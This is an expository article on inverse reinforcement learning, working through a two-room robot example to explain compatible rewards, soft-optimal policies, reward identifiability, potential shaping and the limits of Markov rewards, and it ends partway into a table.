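# Recovering a reward function from a policy, and its use in specifying what an AI agent should value

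## Policies, rewards and the inverse problem

A reward function assigns numerical scores to what an agent does, whether the agent is a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Economists have worked on versions of this problem since the 1930s and control engineers since the 1960s. AI safety researchers became interested because people often cannot write down a formula for what they want a machine to do but can demonstrate it or judge an attempt at it. Reward modelling, a later research programme, trains agents on rewards learned from such demonstrations and judgements.

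### States, policies and values

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a simple model of acting over time. At each step the agent is in some state, which is a full description of its situation, and takes an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A transition consists of a state, an action and the next state, and the reward function R assigns a number to each transition. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this general form and note that averaging over the possible next states always yields a simpler reward that depends only on the state and the action. The two rewards are interchangeable under the transition function used for the averaging, but may not be if the environment changes.

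A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. In the simplest case, the rule depends only on the current state. An agent that cannot observe the whole state may need a policy that depends on its history, the full sequence of actions and observations so far. Treating each history as a separate state reduces this case to the simplest one, but it creates a vast number of states.

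Since rewards arrive over time, the model needs a way of adding them up. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ to the power t of its face value. The value V(s) of a state s under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from s onwards. It satisfies the value equation, also called the Bellman equation after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

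V(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here E is the expectation over the action a, drawn from the policy, and the next state s′, drawn from the transition function. The value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The action value Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in expected discounted reward. Skalse and Abate's slightly stricter definition requires the best action in every state, even those the agent never visits. With finitely many states and actions, at least one such policy exists.

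### Two rooms and two buttons

Suppose a robot can move between two rooms, Desk and Kitchen, and has two actions. "Go" switches rooms and "wait" keeps the robot where it is. The discount factor is 0.9. An observer sees the robot choose "go" at Desk and "wait" in Kitchen, so it goes to Kitchen and stays there.

One reward function that would explain the observed policy, which we call the Kitchen reward, gives 1 for each step that begins in the Kitchen and 0 for each step that begins at Desk. Under this policy, a robot in the Kitchen receives 1 at every step forever, so the value equation is V(Kitchen) = 1 + 0.9 × V(Kitchen), which gives V(Kitchen) = 10. A robot at Desk receives nothing on its first step and is then in the Kitchen, so V(Desk) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. We can test whether the policy is optimal by comparing each button it chooses with the alternative, assuming the robot returns to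 the observed policy afterwards.

| Room | Button | Reward now | Next room | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | go (observed) | 0 | Kitchen | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Desk | wait | 0 | Desk | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Kitchen | wait (observed) | 1 | Kitchen | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Kitchen | go | 1 | Desk | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |

Each deviation lowers the value by 0.9. If no single change of button raises the value in any state, no plan with several changes can raise it either, so the observed policy is optimal for the Kitchen reward.

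Real demonstrators are rarely so consistent, and much of the theory assumes a noisier agent. A soft-optimal policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is a weight λ, the temperature, times the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure that is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The resulting policy has a simple form:

π(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / λ )

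The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the action value and λ is the temperature. This is because the agent chooses its probabilities π in each state to maximise the sum over actions of π(a | s) Q(s, a) − λ π(a | s) log π(a | s), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, Q(s, a) − λ log π(a | s) must be the same for every action, and solving for π gives the formula.

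The Q in this formula includes future randomness bonuses as well as future rewards. The value of a state is λ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)/λ) over the actions, a smoothed version of taking the largest Q. Boltzmann rationality, a closely related assumption, uses the same formula with the ordinary optimal action values, which don't include the bonuses.

In the two-room example, the same button happens to be better under each assumption. At temperature 1, the bonus raises the value of both rooms by about 3.4, so the better button is still worth 0.9 more, and the robot presses it about 71% of the time. At temperature 0.3, it does so 95% of the time. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that a higher temperature makes the agent's choice between actions more even, and that as the temperature falls to zero the agent takes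 the best action.

### From behaviour back to reward

For a fixed environment and discount factor, reinforcement learning maps a reward function to a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover the reward function from the policy. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent's reward determines its behaviour, because a reward that would produce the observed behaviour in a perfect optimiser may not produce it in a noisy one. A reward function that yields the observed policy under the stated model is called a compatible reward. Most IRL algorithms assume an optimal, soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent.

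Cao and colleagues separate two difficulties that are easy to confuse. The first is statistical, because the observer has to estimate the agent's policy from its actions. With enough data, the observer can do this by counting, since the fraction of visits to a state on which the agent takes a given action converges to the policy's probability for that action. The second difficulty remains even if the observer knows the policy perfectly, because several rewards can fit the same policy, and more observations of the same agent in the same environment cannot distinguish them.

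The question is older than machine learning. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference, that consumers' choices show what they prefer. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left them better off. A typical condition in the theory is that someone who buys one bundle of goods when they could afford another must never buy the second when they could afford the first. Samuelson did not at first think of this as recovering a hidden utility function. According to Isaac's lecture notes on the theory, he hoped to rid consumer theory of the concept of utility altogether, and only by 1947 allowed that the two approaches might complement each other. Later economists mostly stressed that axioms about choices and axioms about preferences are equivalent.

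Control theorists took up the question in the early 1960s, with Kalaba and Bellman's *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* (1963) and, a year later, a paper by Rudolf Kalman. Kalman's problem, which could be stated the same way today, was to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a policy, and a performance index is a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with a single control variable, a linear control law and quadratic costs. In that class, a stable law is optimal for some cost exactly when its "return difference" has a magnitude of at least one at every frequency. Because only quadratic costs are allowed, some stable laws fail this test. Engineers already used the return difference to measure how well feedback suppresses variations in a system's components,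 so the theorem connected optimality to an older standard of good design.

Economists returned to the dynamic version in the 1970s. In 1978, for example, Thomas Sargent tried to infer wages from changes in firms' demand for labour over time. By the late 1980s, econometricians had a full framework, dynamic discrete choice, for inferring people's preferences from their sequences of decisions. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the standard form of dynamic discrete choice is the same probabilistic model as soft-optimal IRL, which two communities developed for decades using different terms.

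The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the machine-learning version of the problem and named it inverse reinforcement learning. His *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) set out the problem without offering an algorithm. As Adams, Cody and Beling (2022) describe it in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell's observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information reaching the agent, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. The varying circumstances matter because an observer confined to one environment has much less evidence. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and gave the first three algorithms. Two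 of them require the entire policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories. The paper also named two uses that the field still pursues, which are teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations and finding out what a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimising.

### Why recover the reward at all

Someone who only wants a second robot to behave like the first, in the same two rooms, does not need a reward function. They can use behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrated actions. Even methods that infer a reward do not need to find the right one for this purpose. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, although the algorithm may never find that reward. Skalse and Abate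 argue that an inferred reward only has to help when the purpose is imitation, but has to be correct when the purpose is to understand what an agent wants.

The first reason to recover a reward function from a policy is that the reward can be shorter. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. In a building with two rooms, the reward is no shorter than the policy, since each needs one entry per room. In a building with a hundred rooms, the policy needs an instruction for every room, but the reward is still "1 in the Kitchen, 0 elsewhere".

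A shorter description should also be easier to learn. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), a study of how developers fine-tune AI models, proposes that for many practical problems, checking whether an answer is good takes a simpler function than producing one. A learner would then need fewer examples to learn the reward, which checks answers, than the matching policy, which produces them. This is a conjecture about the problems people care about, and it would fail for a task whose reward is as complex as the behaviour.

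The main reason given in the literature for recovering a reward function is that it transfers to new settings. Cao and colleagues trace this reason to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that models fitted to people's past decisions break down when a government changes its policy, because people then change their decision rules. Predicting the new decisions requires knowing what people were trying to achieve. The same problem arises if an electrician swaps the robot's wiring, so that "go" now keeps it in place and "wait" switches rooms. A clone of the old policy presses "go" at Desk and stays there for ever, earning nothing. An agent that has the Kitchen reward and knows the new wiring works out that it should press "wait" at Desk and "go" in the Kitchen, and the values are 9 and 10 again.

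Experiments support this, within limits. Adams and colleagues report a 2013 comparison by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in which estimating the reward first did worse than copying when the reward was complicated and the environment stayed fixed, because the extra step added error. It did clearly better when the reward was simple or the environment's dynamics changed. The same group later found that IRL could outperform copying with complicated rewards too, given a good representation of the reward and the dynamics.

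The survey also claims too much when it states that a learned reward does not depend on the environment's dynamics. This may hold for the demonstrator's true reward, but an algorithm returns a reward compatible with the demonstrator's behaviour, which may differ from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard behavioural models, this ambiguity does no harm while the learned reward is used in its original environment, but that robust transfer to a new one is not guaranteed. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which the copied policy can behave meaninglessly in a changed environment, and planning with an arbitrary compatible reward produces behaviour that bears little relation to the expert's. Transfer becomes possible when the demonstrations come from environments with sufficiently different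 dynamics. Because expert demonstrations are expensive, current work such as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tries to choose those dynamics well.

A recovered reward may also let a machine outperform its teacher. For example, the soft-optimal robot at temperature 1 presses the better button 71% of the time. Starting at Desk, it collects an expected discounted Kitchen reward of 6.4, compared with 9 for the optimal policy. A clone of this robot reproduces its mistakes and so also collects 6.4. An engineer who infers the Kitchen reward from the robot's demonstrations, and then maximises it without the randomness bonus, gets a policy that collects 9.

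Whether that counts as an improvement depends on whether the other 29% of button presses were mistakes. In the econometricians' model the agent makes no mistakes, because each option carries a private random payoff that changes from moment to moment, and the agent always takes the option that is best at the time. Kang shows that, for suitably scaled payoffs, this agent and the soft-optimal one produce identical choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Someone who occasionally stays at the desk because a phone call is worth taking has not made a mistake, and a machine that goes to the kitchen every time on that person's behalf serves them worse.

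## Why a reward function can be found for any policy

Every policy maximises some reward function, because an observer can choose the reward after seeing the policy. If the policy is deterministic, meaning that it takes one fixed action in each state, it is enough to reward the agent for that action. If the policy is random, the observer computes the reward from its action probabilities, and the agent must maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. If the policy has memory, the state must include the agent's history. The claim no longer holds if the reward cannot depend on the action, or if a single reward has to capture an arbitrary set of acceptable policies.

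### Paying for the observed action

Write π(s) for the action that a deterministic policy π takes in state s. The indicator reward pays for that action and for nothing else:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, pair this reward with a "greedy" agent, which considers only the next reward and so follows π. A far-sighted agent follows π too. The reward at each step is at most 1, so for any discount factor γ below 1, the total discounted reward is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Following π achieves this maximum from every state. An agent that takes any other action receives 0 now and at most γ/(1 − γ) later, so its total is at least 1 lower. The argument doesn't use the transition function, so it holds in every environment.

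For the two-room robot that goes to the Kitchen and stays there, the indicator reward gives each room a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In either room, pressing the wrong button once and then returning to the policy has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The reward for the observed action need not be 1, and it can safely vary between states if the smallest reward is more than γ times the largest. No state's reward is then large enough to justify a detour. Cao and colleagues remark that any positive reward will do, even one that differs between states, but this is wrong for an agent that looks ahead. Suppose "go" at Desk earns 1 and "wait" in the Kitchen earns 0.01. A robot that stays in the Kitchen forever collects only 0.1. If it presses "go" instead, it earns nothing on that step but returns to Desk, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09. Discounted by one step, that is about 0.98, so the observed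 policy is no longer optimal.

### Random policies

The indicator reward cannot reproduce a robot that presses one button 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. If the robot is soft-optimal with temperature λ, a different reward works:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so this log-policy reward is never positive either, and it is lower for actions the policy is less likely to take.

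To check that the reward λ log π(a | s) works, we can use the equation for the value of a state to a soft-optimal agent, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where the sum runs over the actions. If V is zero in every state, the future adds nothing to the action values, so Q(s, a) equals the reward, λ log π(a | s). Dividing by λ and taking the exponential gives π(a | s). These probabilities sum to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so V = 0 satisfies the equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1. The soft-optimal policy is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), which equals π(a | s), so that policy is π. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) give this proof with the temperature set to 1 in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Cao and colleagues had already derived a larger family of rewards that includes this one.

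With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the robot gets a reward of −0.105 for pressing the likelier button and −2.303 for pressing the other. Its average reward per step is 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) = −0.325. The entropy of these probabilities is 0.325, so the expected reward plus the entropy bonus is zero at every step.

Any policy other than π scores lower. A robot that always presses the more likely button has a penalty of only 0.105 but gets no bonus, so it scores 0.105 less than π per step, or 1.05 less over the discounted future. A robot that presses both buttons equally often has an average penalty of 1.204 and a bonus of 0.693, so it scores 0.511 less per step. In general, the difference per step is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the robot's probabilities and those of π. This standard measure of how much two distributions differ is zero only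 when they are identical, so π is the only soft-optimal policy for this reward.

The construction requires every action to have a nonzero probability, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It also depends on the form of the bonus. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers agents with other bonuses and points out that the same behaviour then yields a different reward. If the bonus is minus half the sum of the squared probabilities, and the robot has no preference between the rooms, the 90–10 split implies that the reward for one button is 0.8 higher than for the other. With the entropy bonus, the difference was 2.2. The probabilities therefore determine the size of the rewards only once the form of the bonus is specified.

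Neither proof above depends on the number of states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory of entropy-bonus rewards from finite to general state and action spaces.

### Policies with memory

Suppose the robot waits in the Kitchen for two steps and then goes back to Desk. Its next button depends on how long it has been in the Kitchen, so no rule that rewards one fixed button in each room can match its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann handle such cases in a footnote by encoding the whole history in the state. The indicator reward is then given for whatever action the policy takes after that history, and the proof holds without changes.

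With two buttons, more than a million sequences of presses are possible after 20 steps, and the reward needs an entry for each. A much smaller state would work in this example, because the robot only has to remember how long it has been in the Kitchen, but in general there is no guarantee that a smaller state will be enough.

According to *Utility versus Reward function*, a single score for an entire history can always be turned into rewards given along the way if the history has a fixed end. If the history goes on forever, some bounded scores have no corresponding reward function, and for others the rewards may have to grow without limit. This does not affect the indicator reward, which only has to reproduce a policy, not somebody's scores for all the histories the policy avoids.

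### Rewards that depend only on the state

If rewards depend only on states, some policies have no informative reward. Ng and Russell's early method made this assumption, and many people would share it because they think of a goal as a state of affairs, such as being in the Kitchen.

Take a robot that presses "go" in both rooms and so paces back and forth forever. Let a step that begins at Desk pay x and a step that begins in the Kitchen pay y, whichever button the robot presses. At Desk, "go" is worth x + 0.9 × V(Kitchen) and "wait" is worth x + 0.9 × V(Desk). For "go" to be optimal there, V(Kitchen) must be at least V(Desk). In the Kitchen the same comparison requires V(Desk) to be at least V(Kitchen). The two values are therefore equal. Calling both of them V, the value equations are

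V = x + 0.9V and V = y + 0.9V

and so x = y. The only state-only rewards that make pacing optimal are constant, and a constant reward makes every other policy optimal as well.

A button affects a state-only reward only through the room it leads to, but the pacing robot acts as if each room were better than the other. A reward that can depend on the action avoids this problem because it can be 1 for "go" in either room.

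Even with a randomness bonus, some policies fit no state-only reward. For a soft-optimal robot, the log-odds of "go" are 0.9 × (V(Kitchen) − V(Desk))/λ at Desk and the negative of that in the Kitchen, so the two probabilities of "go" must add up to 1. A state-only reward can therefore fit a robot that presses "go" 90% of the time at Desk and 10% of the time in the Kitchen, but not one that presses it 90% of the time in both rooms.

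### Ties, and sets of acceptable policies

An agent without a randomness bonus has no reason to mix two actions unless they are equally good. If they are, every mixture is equally good. A reward that makes the 90–10 robot optimal therefore also makes a 10–90 robot optimal, as well as a robot that never presses one of the buttons.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some Markovian reward if and only if it consists of all policies that choose from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies for a given reward share the same action values, so the list for each state consists of the actions with the highest value. Therefore, no Markovian reward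 makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. For a single deterministic policy, each list has one action, so a reward always exists, and Skalse and Abate call the problem "rather trivial".

Designers often want something less specific than one policy. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function alone. The reward must be Markov, meaning it can depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history. One kind of task they study is a set of acceptable policies. A reward captures the set if every policy in it is optimal and every other policy is worse.

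Their simplest failure has two states and two actions. In the two-room building it amounts to asking the robot to use each button in exactly one room. There are four deterministic policies, and two of them are acceptable:

| At Desk | In the Kitchen | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| go | wait | yes |
| wait | go | yes |
| go | go | no |
| wait | wait | no |

Suppose some Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal in every room. Then "go" and "wait" are both optimal at Desk and in the Kitchen. Any policy that takes an optimal action in every room is optimal, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal too. In an appendix, Abel and colleagues show that changing the transition function or the discount factor does not solve the problem. A Markov reward cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid either, because switching between two optimal directions is also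 optimal.

Some sets can be handled by requiring only that the reward rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. If three of the four policies are acceptable and only "wait" in both rooms is not, no reward makes exactly those three optimal, but a reward can still rank all three above the fourth. No reward can do this for the set in the table. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given set or determines that none exists. They ran it on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures therefore occur beyond hand-picked examples, although random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people care about.

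In another of the paper's examples, the only acceptable policy is for a robot to start at Desk, wait there forever, and press "go" if it were ever in the Kitchen. The indicator reward makes the prescribed button strictly better in every room, including the Kitchen, which the robot never visits. No reward can give this policy a higher value at the starting state than a policy that differs only by pressing "wait" in the Kitchen, because neither robot ever gets there. The example is therefore a counterexample to the indicator reward only if policies are compared solely by their value at the starting state.

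The 2021 theorem is only that some finite environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates it as holding for every finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, a Markov reward can make any non-empty set of actions the optimal set.

### Rankings of policies and outcomes

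Even a reward with the right optimal policy may be a poor guide for an agent that never finds that policy. Skalse and Abate make this point about robotics, where finding the best policy is usually infeasible. They therefore require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones that a training algorithm might produce.

Under this standard, Markov rewards cannot express many ordinary preferences. Suppose a designer scores a delivery robot separately for speed and for safety. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the two scores. If the designer judges each policy by its lower score, no Markov reward gives the same ranking, except in degenerate cases. A designer may also be cautious about risk, and prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing.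 In general, no new Markov reward builds that caution into an agent that maximises an expected sum.

Some instructions concern what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". If the environment is known, the designer can work out in advance which states allow a return and choose a suitable reward. But no single ordinary reward expresses the instruction in every environment.

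These results show what Markov rewards cannot do but leave open which preferences such rewards can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) answers that question. The hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. The paper starts from preferences over histories, and over gambles between histories, without mentioning any policy or environment.

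The first four conditions set by Bowling and colleagues are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Any two gambles must be comparable, and preferences must not be circular. Mixing two options with the same third option must not change which is preferred. If one option lies between two others in preference, some gamble on the outer two must be as good as the middle one. These axioms guarantee a utility function u whose expected value ranks the gambles. The reward for each step can then be defined as the amount by which that step raises u. But this reward may depend on the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

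A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The strength of the preference between the longer histories must equal the strength of the preference between A and B, multiplied by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on t. Together the five axioms hold if and only if some reward r and discount γ satisfy

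u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every step t and history h, with u ranking the gambles. The discount may vary from step to step, which lets the theorem cover tasks with a definite end as well as tasks that continue forever.

The each-button-once task violates the fifth axiom, which says that putting a common step in front of two histories may weaken or erase a preference between them but can never reverse it. If the robot has already pressed "go" at Desk, "wait" is the better choice in the Kitchen. If it has pressed "wait" at Desk, "go" is better. Abel and several co-authors showed in 2022 that a richer state solves the problem. If the state records which button the robot used in the other room, the reward can depend on that record. The preferences a Markov reward can express are therefore limited by what the state records.

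Bowling and colleagues also object to defining goals by behaviour. They adopt John McCarthy's view that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If the goal is itself a policy, the agent has little to compute, because it only has to execute the policy or translate it into another form. "Surely intelligence involves more meaningful computation than this?" they ask. They therefore define goals as preferences over outcomes, which leaves the agent to work out how to bring those outcomes about.

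### What the construction buys

The complaint applies fully to the indicator reward. Nobody can write it down without already knowing the policy, and an agent that maximises it doesn't need to plan, because the reward at each step already identifies the right action. An observer could just as easily construct one for a thermostat or a table of randomly chosen actions, so we learn nothing about the agent from the fact that such a reward exists.

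The indicator reward also lacks the main advantage of a reward over a copied policy. After the electrician swaps the wiring of the two buttons, an agent with this reward presses "go" at Desk forever, just as a clone of the old policy would, and still collects the maximum of 10 under that reward.

The log-policy reward carries somewhat more information, provided the observed agent is soft-optimal. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the difference in value between any two policies is then the same under the log-policy reward as under the agent's true reward, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. Starting from Desk, the soft-optimal robot at temperature 1 collected 6.4 of the Kitchen reward, against 9 for the optimal policy. Under the log-policy reward the values are −6.0 and −3.4, so the difference is 2.6 in both cases. An observer who sees only the button presses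 can therefore measure how much reward the robot loses through its noise. The result depends on treating the robot's probabilities as a measure of how much it values each action, which a deterministic policy does not allow. It also fails after the rewiring, when the log-policy reward is still higher for the old buttons.

The construction guarantees that, for any single policy a designer might want, some reward function makes it optimal. The reward-modelling programme relies on a guarantee of this kind. Because of this guarantee, saying only that an existing agent maximises a reward rules nothing out. A narrower claim can be false, as "this robot cares only about which room it is in" is of the pacing robot, unless the robot has no preferences at all. Kalman's restriction to quadratic costs likewise excluded some stable control laws.

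## How many reward functions fit the same policy

Every policy is compatible with infinitely many reward functions, even if the observer knows the policy exactly and knows that the agent is rational. A perfectly optimal agent reveals only which action is best in each state. A soft-optimal agent also reveals how much better that action is by how often it takes the others, which leaves the reward function with one free number per state. Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the reward is used in the environment where it was inferred, but it can do serious harm in other environments.

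### Ng and Russell's inequality

The condition for optimal agents in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is simplest when the reward depends only on the state. List the state rewards in a column R and the state values in a column V. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The value equation becomes V = R + γPV, and its solution is

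V = (I − γP)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, so its entries are discounted counts of visits to each state. A robot that starts at Desk, goes to the Kitchen and stays there makes one visit to Desk and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to the Kitchen. A robot that starts in the Kitchen makes 10 discounted visits there and none to Desk.

The policy is optimal if no single change of action raises the value. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does, so it drops out of the comparison, as Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides. Only the value of the next state matters. If P′ is the transition matrix for an alternative action, then PV must be at least P′V in every state. Substituting the solution for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

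(P − P′)(I − γP)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every alternative action

With n states and k actions, this amounts to n(k − 1) linear inequalities.

In the two-room building, let each step that begins at Desk pay x and each step that begins in the Kitchen pay y. Then V(Desk) = x + 9y and V(Kitchen) = 10y. In both rooms the observed button leads to the Kitchen and the other button leads to Desk, so both inequalities require 10y ≥ x + 9y, or

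y ≥ x

Every reward function that gives at least as much reward in the Kitchen as at the Desk therefore fits the policy. One example gives 1,000 in the Kitchen and nothing at the Desk, and another gives a penalty of 49 in the Kitchen and 50 at the Desk. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy and address it by adding a rule for choosing one reward function from the set.

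If the reward can also depend on the button, even more rewards fit. Let p be the payment for the observed button at Desk and q the payment for the observed button in the Kitchen. The values are now V(Desk) = p + 9q and V(Kitchen) = 10q. Comparing the two buttons in each room shows that the policy is optimal if

- "wait" at Desk pays at most 0.1p + 0.9q, and
- "go" in the Kitchen pays at most 1.9q − 0.9p.

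The observer can choose any p and q, and then any rewards for the other two buttons that do not exceed these limits. The Kitchen reward function has p = 0 and q = 1, so the limits are 0.9 and 1.9. Its rewards for the other two buttons are 0 and 1, each 0.9 below its limit. The indicator reward function has p = q = 1, so both limits are 1, and its rewards for the other two buttons are 0.

### Changes that leave an optimal policy alone

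Some changes to a reward never affect which policies are optimal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every value by that number, so the best action stays the best. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value. In the two rooms, adding 1 to each step's reward raises both values by 10.

Adding a constant to the reward can change the optimal policy unless the task goes on forever. Suppose a robot gets a reward of -1 for each step it spends in a building and nothing after it leaves, so it leaves as soon as it can. If a designer adds 2 to the reward for each step inside, the robot gains 1 per step and never leaves.

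Potential shaping is a much larger family of changes. Ng and two colleagues introduced it in 1999. It lets a designer give a learning agent hints along the way without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), which can be any number for each state, and replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, the agent's reward increases by the discounted potential of the state it enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves. Along any path, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it one step later. Only the subtraction for the starting state, s₀, remains, so the total changes by −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot affect.

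Take the Kitchen reward and give the Kitchen a potential of 5 and Desk a potential of 0. Under the original wiring, the shaped rewards are:

| Room | Button | Kitchen reward | Shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | go | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 | 4.5 |
| Desk | wait | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | wait | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen | go | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 | −4 |

The robot now earns 4.5 for walking to the Kitchen and 0.5 for each step it stays there. If it follows the observed policy, the value of the Kitchen is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 and the value of the Desk is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The original values were 10 and 9, so each has fallen by the potential of its room. Pressing the wrong button once gives 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 at the Desk and −4 + 0.9 × 9 = 4.1 in the Kitchen. Each mistake still lowers the value by 0.9, and the policy is unchanged.

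Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which every state has the same potential. This does not carry over to tasks that end. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the potential to be zero in any state where the task ends, so it cannot have the same nonzero value in every state.

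The last change matters only when the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose the door at Desk sticks, so that "go" gets the robot through 80% of the time. One reward function could give 0 for either outcome, and another could give 10 for getting through and −40 for failing. The expected reward under the second is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, the same as under the first, so the robot has no reason to act differently. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. It also allows any reward for transitions that cannot happen. For example, when the door works, pressing "go" at Desk never leaves the robot there, so the reward for that transition could be a million.

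### What a noisy agent reveals

A soft-optimal agent reveals more about its reward, because it makes a mistake less often when the mistake would lose more reward. At temperature 1, a robot with the Kitchen reward presses the better button 71% of the time. If its reward were twice as large, it would do so 86% of the time. Scaling the reward therefore changes the policy, so an observer who knows the temperature can rule out scaled versions of the reward. Without the temperature, the observer cannot distinguish a doubled reward from a halved temperature.

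Cao and colleagues give the complete set of compatible rewards for this agent. Take a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward makes π the soft-optimal policy and v its value function:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

The value function includes the bonuses for randomness, and the log-policy reward is the case where v is zero everywhere.

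The proof extends the one for the log-policy reward. Adding the expected discounted value of the next state to the reward cancels the terms in v(s′), which leaves an action value of

Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s)

The extra v(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it changes the state's value from 0 to v(s) and leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The formula also covers every reward that produces π, because each such reward has a value function, and the same steps in reverse put the reward in this form.

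Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward table has nk entries. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because its action probabilities in each state must add to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one value for each state.

The robot in the two rooms has four payments and two independent probabilities, so two numbers are free. Three choices for the robot that presses the better button 71% of the time give these rewards:

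| v(Desk) | v(Kitchen) | Desk, go | Desk, wait | Kitchen, wait | Kitchen, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
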